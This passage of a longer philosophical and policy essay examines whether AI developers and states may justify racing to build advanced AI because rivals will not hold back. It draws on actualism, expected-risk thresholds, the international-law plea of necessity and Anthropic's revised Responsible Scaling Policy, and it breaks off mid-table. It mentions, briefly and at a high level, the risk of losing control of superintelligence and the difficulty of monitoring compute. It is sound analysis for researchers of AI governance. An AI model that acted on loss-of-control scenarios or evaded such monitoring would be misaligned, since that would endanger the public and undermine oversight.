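The comparison is too favorable to the government, because the parent leaves two strangers in a danger she did not create, while a government that builds a dangerous AI system creates a danger to everyone, including the citizens it wants to protect. Dietz also thinks that when an action would be better for every member of a group, the members have a collective reason to take it. He thinks this reason can tip the balance for someone who has made an agreement and expects the other side to keep it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival held back would gain the equivalent of 10 points of catastrophe risk by building anyway. If the two had signed a treaty and the rival was keeping it, the collective reason would have to outweigh that gain, together with whatever weight the state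 gives to its promise and to the people in other countries its system would endanger.

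## When collective restraint counts as an available option

Critics of the AI race say that the developers could all hold back. For collective restraint to count as an option for a single developer, "could" has to mean more than that each developer is able to switch off its computers. Every burglar in a city is able to stay home tonight, but residents still lock their doors because they can't count on all the burglars doing so.

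### Three tests of what people could do together

*The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (Lawford-Smith 2012) gives an example that counts against the weakest test, on which a joint act is an option if it is physically possible. The German army had the weapons, training and proximity to Hitler needed for a coup. But informers were everywhere, the likely penalty for treason was death, and each soldier had sworn a personal oath of loyalty. Anyone who began recruiting would soon have confided in someone who would report him. Lawford-Smith bases what a group can do on what its members can do, so she concludes that the army was probably unable to overthrow Hitler, even though nothing physically stopped the soldiers from doing their parts.

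AI developers are in a much easier position. A company that proposes a pause may lose investors and staff, but its executives won't be shot for it. The company is more like one of the four furniture removers in another of her examples. They have dropped a piano on a child and can free the child if each of them lifts a corner.

A more demanding test, common in political philosophy, is whether the joint act would probably succeed if the parties tried. Restraint can fail this test because of practical obstacles. For example, governments that tried to stop all dangerous AI development would fail if they had no way to find secret projects. But unwillingness does not count as an obstacle. A rival with no intention of stopping would certainly succeed if it tried to stop, so its restraint still counts as feasible.

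In *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2012), Lawford-Smith avoids this result for groups that cannot make decisions together. On her account, an outcome is feasible only if some person or organised group has an action with a positive chance of bringing it about. A fruit-pickers' union, for example, can pick a vineyard's grapes before they go bad. If one person is willing to pick and the others nearby are not, she would say that picking the grapes is not feasible, although they would manage it if they all tried. Two rival companies that cannot decide anything jointly are not an organised group in this sense. In *What 'We'?* (2015), Lawford-Smith, like Collins, denies that uncoordinated groups have obligations, while *Distributing Collective Obligation* argues that even the people of the world at large may have some.

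Lawford-Smith's account still leaves room for the critics, because a single developer may be able to do something that has some chance of getting both to hold back, such as persuading its rival or persuading a government to stop them both. She also prefers to treat feasibility as a matter of degree and weigh it against how desirable the outcome is, so a small chance of avoiding a catastrophe may deserve more attention than a large chance of avoiding a nuisance.

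Whether an option is available also depends on the time allowed. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class now and speak it later. Similarly, two governments that cannot inspect each other's data centres this year might be able to in two years if they start work now. The lack of a workable treaty today is therefore a poor reason to exclude collective restraint from the available options.

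On the strictest test, collective restraint is an option for a developer only if it will happen once that developer does its part. This protects the developer from acting on a false hope, but it is too crude. If a rival has a 60% chance of following, the developer cannot rely on it to do so, but that chance may still be high enough to make holding back the safer choice.

| Situation | Physically possible | Would succeed if the parties tried | Will happen if one developer does its part |
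|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is waiting for a credible offer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rival is able to stop but determined to build | Yes | Yes | No |
| Governments are willing, but cannot find secret projects | Yes | No | No |

Critics and developers usually disagree about rivals who are determined to develop AI. The same disagreement arises in moral philosophy about one's own determination to act badly.

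### The professor who will not write the review

In "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discuss a procrastinating professor who is asked to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and he is able to do both. But if he accepts, he will never write it, whereas if he refuses, someone else will. *Possibilists* think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action available to him. *Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he should refuse, because what he ought to do now depends on what he would actually do later.

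As Lawford-Smith reports, Jackson and Pargetter explain the apparent contradiction by considering two lists of the professor's options. If the list includes accepting and writing the review, he ought to do that. If it contains only refusing and accepting without writing, he ought to refuse. Lawford-Smith objects that the professor has only one list, which includes writing the review because he can write it, even though he won't.

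The professor's problem has the same structure as Regan's puzzle about the two buttons. If accepting and writing is worth 10, refusing 6, and accepting without writing 0, then the professor today and the professor next month are in much the same position as Whiff and Poof, except that they are the same person. That makes possibilism attractive here, because it seems too convenient for him to cite his own laziness as a reason to turn down work.

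That objection is much weaker when the failing is someone else's. The professor can decide to write the review, but a developer cannot decide whether its rival holds back. A person can therefore be a possibilist about their own future conduct and still treat other people's conduct as a fact to plan around. In another of Lawford-Smith's examples, ideally nobody would assault women and women would carry no weapons. Since some people do assault women, perhaps women ought to carry weapons for defence, and in doing so they would not be excusing any failing of their own.

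A developer that compares itself with this woman has a point, although its "weapon" endangers everyone else. But the two developers together cannot make that comparison. If someone asks why they don't stop, and they answer that they aren't going to, they are giving the professor's excuse. A single company gives the same excuse when it says it could never keep to a pause because its managers would lose patience. The company is predicting its own conduct, which it can change.

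Actualism can also count against building. A developer may plan to build quickly now and slow down when its systems become dangerous. If it would not in fact slow down, starting the project is like accepting the review. An actualist would tell the developer to compare holding back with what it will actually do, which is to build quickly throughout.

### How likely the rival must be to follow

An assessment of a developer's options should include its influence on its rival, as Eggert's suggested duty to influence others implies. The more influence the developer has, the less it matters whether we judge it by its own options or by those it and its rival have together.

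The two-developer example shows how much influence is enough. Assume that the rival will build if the developer builds, and let *q* be the chance that it holds back if the developer does. Building then leaves a risk of 20%. Holding back leaves 5% if the rival follows and 25% if it does not, so the expected risk, in percent, is

5*q* + 25(1 − *q*) = 25 − 20*q*.

This is below 20 when *q* is above 25%. A developer that thinks its rival will probably carry on regardless may therefore still have to hold back, because following would reduce the risk by much more than holding back alone would raise it. In the earlier notation, where *R*₂, *R*₁ and *R*₀ are the risks when both, one or neither builds, restraint is safer when

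*q* > (*R*₁ − *R*₂) / (*R*₁ − *R*₀).

The numerator is what a developer loses by holding back alone, and the denominator is the difference in outcome between a rival building and a rival also holding back.

The threshold was 20% when the rival's choice did not depend on the developer's. It is slightly higher here because the developer no longer risks building while its rival holds back, the most dangerous outcome. If the rival would hold back with probability *r* even when the developer builds, building carries a risk of 20 + 5*r*, and the threshold for *q* falls to 25% × (1 − *r*). When the developer has no influence on the rival, *q* and *r* are equal and the threshold is again 20%.

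Other assumptions change it more:

| Case | Both build | Only the rival builds | Neither builds | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 25 | 5 | 25% |
| The developer can resume if the rival refuses | 20 | 22 | 5 | 12% |
| The rival is more careless | 20 | 30 | 5 | 40% |
| A state counts domination by the rival as a further loss of 30 | 20 | 55 | 5 | 70% |

Choosing a temporary pause therefore takes much less optimism than choosing a permanent exit, while a state that fears domination needs a great deal of optimism to choose restraint. Giving extra weight to the risks one creates oneself lowers the threshold. In the original example, the developer's own system accounts for 8 of the 20 points of risk. If those 8 points are weighted by 1.5, building scores 24 and restraint is better once *q* exceeds 5%.

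Having many rivals usually makes collective restraint harder. Suppose there are five, each decides independently, and one remaining builder is enough to keep the risk at 25%. The chance that all five follow is *q*⁵, so each must be about 76% likely to follow for the joint chance to exceed a quarter. But a developer's departure may also matter less when several others remain to check one another. If it would raise the risk only from 20% to 21%, a joint chance of about 6% is enough, so each of the five needs to be only about 57% likely to follow. The rivals' decisions also need not be independent. A law that binds all five would replace their separate chances with one, the chance that the law passes and works.

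Lawford-Smith proposes that when an organised group needs every member's contribution, each member must do their share unless they reasonably believe that someone else will not. Under this rule, a developer with no idea how its rival will respond would still have to show restraint. The original example also favours restraint in this case, since restraint carries a 15% risk if the rival is equally likely to show restraint or not. If each developer's restraint would lower the risk whatever the others did, Lawford-Smith would require every member to contribute without waiting for anyone. However, she applies these rules only to organised groups, and rival developers do not form such a group.

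Her rule has the awkward consequence that the furniture removers could escape blame for not lifting the piano by agreeing that none of them will lift it, since each would then reasonably believe that lifting was useless. Lawford-Smith accepts this, but she blames them for the agreement. Developers can reach a similar position without agreeing on anything. If each announces that nothing will make it stop, each gives the others evidence that restraint is hopeless, and shares the blame for making it hopeless.

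### Whether racing makes rivals race

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that countries have considerable influence over one another's decisions to race, which means acting mainly to obtain artificial general intelligence before anyone else. They judge racing by a country's own interest and start from assumptions that favour it, including that the winner could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to dominate everyone else.

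They start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs step by step. The first change lowers the payoff when both sides race. Making AI do what its developers intend would not prevent misuse, a preventive war or a gradual loss of human influence. Laws and institutions take time to adapt, and finding out that a system is dangerous is of little use if competition makes it impossible for developers to stop. Doubling the speed of development also halves the time researchers have to study each generation of systems before the next.

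The next change lowers the value of racing alone. A small lead may not be enough for domination, and a rival can steal a finished model or sabotage the project. The last change raises the value of mutual restraint, because cooperation and deterrence can reduce the remaining dangers.

The table below shows their payoffs for one country. The last two columns, calculated from these payoffs, show how likely the rival must be to hold back before the country does better by holding back too. The first of these columns applies if the rival decides independently, and the second applies if the rival always races when the country does.

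| Version | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races | Independent rival | Rival races if this country does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never | 67% |
| Greater dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never | 33% |
| Smaller prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never | 33% |
| Benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 20% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that their percentages are illustrations and only the order of the payoffs matters. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once the prize is smaller, but in that version it still does better if the rival races and equally well if the rival does not. A country could therefore never gain by holding back against a rival that decides independently. Holding back brings a gain only in the last revision, which assumes that cooperation can work. Someone who doubts that assumption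 can accept everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the dangers of a race and still recommend racing.

This changes if a country can influence its rival. Even with the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, a country does better to hold back if there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will follow. But a rival with the same payoffs would be tempted to race alone, because it would get 4 instead of 3. It has a selfish reason to follow only if it expects the first country to notice cheating and start racing again. Restraint is therefore more likely to spread if others can see it and know that it is conditional.

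Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing provokes rivals. A country that races may convince others that they must race too or face domination, and that mutual restraint is impossible, even if it had been possible before. They add that a country which holds back can still use diplomacy and deterrence to influence a rival that has started to race. In July 2025 they did not think a race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models.

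A country that is not trying to be first may still be building dangerous AI, perhaps for profit, so evidence that China is not trying to be first is only weak evidence that it would hold back if the United States did. It does suggest that China has not yet committed itself to winning whatever the consequences.

They also decline to say whether a country should race if its rival is *certain* to race no matter what, a certainty they consider unrealistic. Their payoffs would favour racing in that case, by 1 to 0, but they note that the figures do not reflect how much worse human extinction may be than domination by a rival. Their argument therefore does not refute a developer's defence if the developer is right that its rival will race regardless. Anyone who uses the argument against such a developer has to show that the rival might still choose not to race.

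### The case that rivals will not follow

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and writes, in a line Katzke and Futerman quote, that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, a rival has little reason to pause when the leading country does, because that pause gives the rival its best chance of winning. A rival that can continue in secret also gives up nothing by promising to stop.

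He also thinks racing can serve safety. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, his plan is for the United States to build a healthy lead and then use part of it to make its systems safe. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. So he too expects rivals to accept limits eventually, but only after they have fallen behind.

Others have since taken up parts of this view. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain military superiority. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win the race. But the importance of winning doesn't settle how likely a rival would be to follow an American pause, because a country that very much wants to win could still prefer a reliable agreement to a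 contest it might lose.

The case for racing does not depend on certainty that a rival will build. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example in which the United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If the United States refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will develop it, which the United States considers just as disastrous, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about national survival will therefore build, even though China probably would not have. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too.

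That figure depends heavily on the 10%. If the risk from building were 40%, the required confidence would fall to 60%. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the case for racing is sound, the risk must be high. A system that could defeat every army on Earth would be extremely dangerous if its owners lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed to leave all rivals behind would give them little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of such a system could also overthrow their own government.

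*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a safe lead may be impossible, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose permanently would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before that happened. The rival might hold back because it did not understand the technology, but then it would not be racing. It might not know how close the leader was to winning, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. It might think it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. This is a strong reply to the claim that a comfortable lead makes racing safe. It is weaker against someone who expects the rival to give in without a fight, and the paper also says it is hard to imagine either superpower starting a war over ostensibly harmless research.

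Aschenbrenner's plan also resembles the professor's. Building a lead may be better than holding back if one then uses it to work on safety, but much worse if one never does. In their October 2026 paper, Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that the Trump administration has announced its aim of global AI dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe. An actualist who expects this to continue would reject the plan, even if a more cautious government could carry it out well.

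The paper finds no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have created and spread almost all of the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. But it also says China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. The paper therefore treats China's conduct as something that American conduct can push toward racing or away from it.

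They also point out that a country can share safety research without waiting for anyone else to act. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country that finds a way to make AI safer has a similar reason to share it, because it would also suffer if a rival lost control of its AI. Sharing helps even if the rival does not hold back. In the two-developer example, if shared research reduced the risk from a lone rival from 25% to 21%, and the other risks stayed the same, the developer would need only about a 6% chance that its rival would follow if it held back.

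### How much trust an agreement needs

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a game in which each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A state that defects alone gets 2, and one that cooperates alone gets 0. If *c* is the chance that the other state cooperates, cooperating is worth 10*c* and defecting is worth 1 + *c*, so cooperation is better when *c* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. They infer that even highly imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement.

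This follows only if cooperating alone is not much worse than being in a race. If cooperating alone were worth −20 instead of 0, the state would need to be about 72% confident. Defenders of racing would choose a figure like this because they think a state that holds back alone may lose its independence for good. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a race also threatens a state's survival, so the values of the two outcomes should be closer. The trust an agreement needs therefore depends on how bad the two outcomes are relative to each other, as well as on the benefits of cooperation.

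Inspections can reassure a state that the other side is complying and give it time to respond if the other side cheats. Suppose inspectors would detect cheating 80% of the time, and a developer that discovers cheating can resume work in time to limit the risk to 22%. The expected risk when the rival cheats is then 22.6%, and the threshold for *q* falls from 25% to about 15%. For the state that fears domination, suppose early warning reduces the loss from 55 points to 24. The same inspectors would lower its threshold from 70% to about 40%, so imperfect inspections are more useful to the side that is more afraid.

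### Whether anyone could check

Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be hard to hide as long as it requires enormous data centres. Satellites could spot the construction, and states could add outside auditors, whistleblower protections and controls built into the chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect that the most advanced AI may continue to need large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor.

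It is easier to locate a data centre than to learn what its owner is doing inside. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, think arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a state's other military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that control is easiest when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and the technology is not yet part of everyday economic and military life. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman believe superintelligence would meet both, because it would need a distinctive project and nobody would yet depend on it.

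Their claim is doubtful if companies reach superintelligence by gradually enlarging the general-purpose systems they already sell. The forbidden and permitted projects might then use the same buildings, chips and staff, and an agreement would have to draw a line between two versions of the same product. Inspectors would need to know how much computing a company had used and what its system could do, which is the kind of information that companies and governments want to keep secret.

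Much of the research on verification since 2024 addresses this problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work from 2025 on mechanisms built into chips and on protecting both sides' secrets during outside evaluations. They say a central research challenge is to learn enough about compliance while revealing as little as possible, and they do not claim that anyone has solved it. They also find few concrete proposals, other than severe economic sanctions, for enforcing an agreement once inspectors discover a violation.

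Watching large data centres will no longer be enough if better algorithms let developers train powerful systems with less computing or across many small sites. Katzke and Futerman accept that this would make control harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* goes further and expects that such algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. It also leaves open whether states would accept the monitoring an agreement needs. A treaty that works for ten years might still be very valuable, because researchers could use the time to make AI safer, but a developer should not count on it as permanent protection.

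States could also try to enforce restraint with threats. In 2025, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, with missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided because this might buy time but could also lead to nuclear war, especially if data centres became so secure that only missiles could stop them. In the two-developer example, threats that raised *q* from 20% to 50% would reduce the expected risk of holding back from 21% to 15%. Restraint would then be safer than building only if the threats themselves added less than five percentage points of risk.

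## How international law treats cooperation and self-made emergencies

A state that breaks a treaty sometimes argues that it had no choice. A court must then decide whether the state's options included steps it could take only with other states' help. AI developers and their critics disagree over a similar question. The court must also decide how to treat a state that helped cause the emergency. International lawyers have written rules on both points, but tribunals have applied them unevenly.

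### The "only way"

The International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the *plea of necessity* in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may use the plea only if breaching its obligation is the "only way" to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation or of the international community as a whole. A state also cannot use the plea if the obligation rules it out or if the state contributed to the emergency.

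The plea of necessity is closer to a lesser-evil justification than to self-defence, because it does not depend on anything the injured state has done. This is one reason the Commission wanted strict limits on it. The classic example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the German chancellor defended by telling parliament that necessity knows no law.

The Commission explains in its commentary that a state cannot plead necessity if it had other lawful means, "even if they may be more costly or less convenient". This is stricter than Lazar's test, which lets a defender weigh the burden each option would place on her. A state that had promised not to build advanced AI could not excuse a breach by saying that slow joint development would be more expensive.

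The Commission also says that a "way" may include cooperation with other states or action through an international organisation, such as protecting a fishery through the regional body responsible for it. A government that considered only its unilateral options would therefore be considering too few. But the cooperative option has to be available, and the Commission's example is an organisation that already exists and has the power to act. In its commentary, the Commission does not say that a joint measure is available merely because states could agree to it, or explain what a state may do when the others refuse.

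A fishing dispute nearly tested this. In 1995, Canada seized a Spanish ship, the *Estai*, on the high seas to stop it overfishing Greenland halibut. An international organisation already regulated fishing there, but Canada thought its measures had failed. Spain replied that the seizure violated the organisation's convention, to which Canada was a party. Canada was in much the same position as a developer who says that negotiations have achieved nothing and it must now act alone. The International Court of Justice found it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided whether Canada was right.

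In 1893, hunters were threatening to wipe out a population of fur seals in waters that belonged to no state. With the hunting season about to start, Russia banned sealing in part of the area, but it called the ban provisional and offered to negotiate a lasting agreement with Britain. An AI developer could likewise keep building while offering to stop if its rivals would. But continued building adds a danger of its own, unlike Russia's ban, which directly reduced the danger to the seals.

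A state must also show that the peril is real. The Commission requires more than a fear that something might happen, but accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. The legal test is therefore evidence-relative, with a high standard of proof. In the two-developer example, even a rival certain to build would create only a 25% chance of catastrophe if it built alone. A court could reasonably treat a 25% risk of extinction as a grave peril in itself, but the Commission's wording does not settle the matter.

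### Hungary's dams and Argentina's crisis

The plea of necessity failed in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989, Hungary suspended and then abandoned its share of the work, citing dangers to the environment. The Court accepted that necessity can excuse a breach, but was not convinced that stopping the work was Hungary's only option. Much of the project was already complete, and Hungary might have solved any problems by other means. The Court also found that Hungary had helped bring about the situation, having asked earlier in 1989 for the work to go faster, so it could not have relied on the plea even if the emergency had been real.

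Hungary pleaded necessity to get out of a project it considered dangerous, so a state can make the plea for stopping a project as well as for building one. A government that joined an international AI project and then lost confidence in its safety might have to meet the same conditions to justify breaking its commitments and leaving.

Two tribunals later disagreed about Argentina, which had suffered a severe economic crisis and defaulted on its debts. During the crisis it ended gas companies' right to calculate their tariffs in dollars, and American investors claimed compensation under a treaty between the two countries. The claimant in *CMS Gas Transmission Company and the Argentine Republic* (2005), a case at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, was a Michigan company with a stake in an Argentine gas pipeline business. The tribunal found that Argentina had other ways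 to respond and that its own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis, though outside events had made it worse. It awarded the company $133.2 million, according to the research institute IISD. A review committee later upheld one of Argentina's objections to the award.

In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), another tribunal accepted that Argentina had been in a state of necessity from December 2001 to April 2003 and excused it from liability for that period. The tribunal thought a broad recovery package was the only means of dealing with the crisis, though Argentina could have drafted the package in several ways. It also held that the investors had not proved that Argentina had contributed to the crisis.

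The tribunals disagreed on whether Argentina's measures were the "only way" partly because they described its conduct differently. A country can much more easily show that it needed *some* sweeping package than that it needed the particular measures it took. Similarly, even if a government must do something about a reckless rival, it may have alternatives to building AI as fast as it can. The tribunals also disagreed over who had to prove what. If critics must prove that a developer helped to start a race, the developer will often escape blame, because much of the evidence will be in its own files and those of its rivals.

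### Doubts about the legal doctrine

These cases are weaker authority than they seem. Robert Sloane's *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012) argues that Article 25 did not simply record existing law. The Court in the Danube case cited the Commission's draft as evidence of the law, and the Commission then cited the Court. Older writers had recognised necessity only when a state's survival was at stake, and Sloane found no international tribunal that had upheld the plea before this century. He also notes that the tribunal in *LG&E* was interpreting an emergency clause in the investment treaty, and thinks the tribunal was wrong to use Article 25 as a guide to that clause.

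Sloane doubts that anyone can apply the rule consistently. National courts can weigh one harm against another because legislatures and earlier decisions have given some indication of which interests matter more. States agree much less about this, and often no court has the power to decide. The exception also tends to grow once it is written down. By Sloane's estimate, states had pleaded necessity about as often in the previous three decades as in the three centuries before. Francisco Orrego Vicuña, who presided over the CMS tribunal, complained that recent decisions were "softening" the doctrine, and wondered whether Spain might soon be able to plead necessity because of unemployment.

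The bar on states that contributed to the emergency is also hard to apply. The Commission says the contribution must be substantial, not incidental or peripheral, but Sloane thinks most states will have contributed to their emergencies in some way. He gives the example of NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia, which Belgium defended as necessary to prevent atrocities in Kosovo. Several scholars have argued that years of poor policy by NATO countries helped cause the crisis. If so, a strict bar could forbid them from saving thousands of people because of their own earlier mistakes. It is also unclear whether a state must have been at fault or need only have helped cause the emergency. If a laboratory published safety research in good faith and a careless rival used it to build faster, the laboratory would have contributed without being at fault.

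Sloane thinks that calling an act necessary often obscures the question of who should bear the loss. In one of his examples, a state diverts a flooding river to avoid $4 million of damage and causes $4 billion of damage downstream. He tentatively suggests excusing such a state temporarily but normally requiring it to compensate those it harms. The International Law Commission also leaves room for compensation, so that a state cannot protect its own interests by simply shifting the loss to an innocent neighbour. This remedy would work for a dam or a gas tariff, but not for an AI catastrophe that left nobody to compensate.

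### People who create their own emergencies

Criminal law has had to deal with individuals who create their own emergencies. Suppose a man carelessly starts a fire that spreads towards a town, and the only way to stop it is to burn his neighbour's field as a firebreak. He should burn the field, since otherwise the town will burn, and a passer-by would be right to help him. Yet it may seem wrong to let him plead necessity, because he started the fire.

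The legal scholar Paul Robinson proposed a solution in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985). He would let the man keep his defence for burning the field but hold him responsible for starting the fire that made burning it necessary. His guilt would depend on his state of mind when he started that fire. He would be as guilty as if he had simply burned the field on purpose if he started the fire as an excuse to destroy it, but guilty only of carelessness if he had been careless.

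The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, has a more limited rule. Someone who recklessly creates an emergency can still plead necessity, except against a charge that requires only recklessness. The man could therefore plead necessity if charged with intentionally destroying the field, but not if charged with recklessly destroying it.

Kimberly Ferzan argues in *Provocateurs* (2013) that no single rule fits everyone who creates the need for their own defence. A provocateur might goad an enemy into attacking so that he can kill the enemy and call it self-defence. Ferzan thinks the provocateur forfeits his right to defend himself, even though the goading does not justify the attack. Robinson would instead accept his claim of self-defence and blame him for the provocation.

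Forfeiture makes the most sense when people are defending themselves. If a man starts a fire that threatens a town and he can save the townspeople, they still have a claim to protection. Likewise, a developer that provoked its rival may have lost some of its right to protect its own market or independence, but the public still has a claim to be protected from the rival's system.

### When each builder is the other's emergency

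Article 25 applies only to states that breach a legal obligation, so it does not cover a company's decision to build advanced AI, or a state's decision to build it when no obligation forbids that. But suppose two states sign a treaty against building advanced AI, then both start building it and cite each other's project as the reason. If each project contributed substantially to the other, neither state can plead necessity and both must stop. In the two-developer example, stopping would reduce the risk from 20% to 5%. The bar on self-made emergencies thus leads to the result that critics of the race want, without assuming that either state could have achieved mutual restraint alone.

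If only one state obeys, however, the risk rises to 25%. Denying the plea discourages states from starting a race, but it can make the world less safe once a race is under way. (A state whose rival broke the treaty first might not need the plea at all, because a serious breach by one side can entitle the other to end the treaty.)

Robinson's approach avoids this problem by judging the two decisions separately. Suppose that before the race began, the rival was certain to build if the developer did, but only 30% likely to build otherwise. Starting carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, while holding back would have carried an 11% risk. Starting was therefore unnecessary, even judged by the developer's own options. If nothing will now make the rival stop, continuing to build is safer than stopping alone. The developer's defence of continuing is then sound, but the developer is still to blame for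 raising the risk by nine percentage points when it started.

A developer that helped to create a danger can have a stronger case for acting against it. On the earlier figures, a developer should hold back if the risks it creates count double, because they then come to 16 points against the 13 it prevents. But suppose it provoked its rival into racing, and is therefore responsible for half of those 13 points. If that half counts double too, the total it prevents is worth 19.5, and building is again the better choice. This does not excuse the developer's misconduct. A man who starts a fire has a stronger duty than a passer-by to put it out, and he is still to blame for the fire.

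He should also accept more of the burden of putting it out. A developer that helped start a race has little ground to complain if a safer alternative would lose it money or its lead. It should therefore be slower than an innocent party to conclude that it has no alternative to building. In this respect, having helped start the race weakens the developer's defence but does not rule it out.

The fire is a poor comparison in one important respect, because the man has finished starting it by the time he has to fight it. If racing makes rivals race, a developer may go on provoking its rivals with every new system, so it cannot treat its contribution as a past mistake. If stopping would give the developer more than a 25% chance of getting its rival to stop as well, its defence fails by its own reasoning, whoever started the race.

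Developers may also disagree about how much each contributed to the race. A small company that joins late can plausibly say that its part was peripheral, but the leading company cannot. With ten developers of similar size, each may claim that its share was too small to matter, as Glover's bandits did.

Robinson's solution also requires a court that can punish the earlier act. A prosecutor can charge the man who started the fire, but there may be no court with the power to judge a government that started an AI race. If such a government can still plead necessity, it may never be punished for starting it. This is the best reason to deny the plea altogether, despite the danger if only one state obeys. States negotiating an AI treaty could reduce this danger by excluding the plea in advance, as Article 25 allows, and by agreeing on what each may do if another cheats.

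## How laboratories and governments argue from each list

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, rewrote its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, around the difference between what one developer can do and what all developers could do together. The first version, published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Under it, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

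### From a fixed limit to a comparison with rivals

In its pause commitment, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models within a limit it had set, whatever its rivals did, so the commitment did not depend on either list of options. In the two-developer example, keeping such a promise would make the world less safe if the rival was certain to build.

Anthropic had left itself an exception for such cases. Williams and Freund report that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, extended this to any case where another developer was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

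Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pause commitment. The company argues that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. In its view, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe.

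This argument considers only the company's own options. It assumes that rivals would probably carry on with weak protections if Anthropic stopped, and that losing a careful developer would add more risk than removing its system would take away. Anthropic gives no estimate of either. It says the situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for, so both assumptions are forecasts.

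When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) offered some evidence that others would not join a slowdown. Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The risks were also hard to demonstrate. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. This left Anthropic with a weak case to put to other companies and governments.

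The company added that some safeguards might be impossible without collective action, citing a RAND report that describes the most demanding standard for protecting AI models from theft as "currently not possible". But a company that cannot secure a very dangerous model can still decline to build it, as the old policy required.

Anthropic's new policy has one column for what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and another for what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk reliably low. For AI that could dramatically speed up research, the company promises ambitious security projects, central records of its AI development and published reports on the risks. Its recommendation to the industry is much more demanding. A developer should argue convincingly that its system would not significantly help even state-backed attackers or the developer's own chief executive to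 cause a catastrophe, and that the system is unlikely to cause one by itself.

These columns correspond closely to a developer's own options and the collective ones. They also show a less obvious benefit of acting together. Anthropic notes that developers who had all joined a credible safety regime would not need to guard their models against one another, so how much security each one needs depends partly on who else has joined.

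Many of Anthropic's plans are public goals rather than firm commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards. But Anthropic also chose the goal and judged the result, and Williams and Freund worry about a company evaluating its own work.

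### When Anthropic promises to wait

An appendix to the policy contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, there are three:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
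| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
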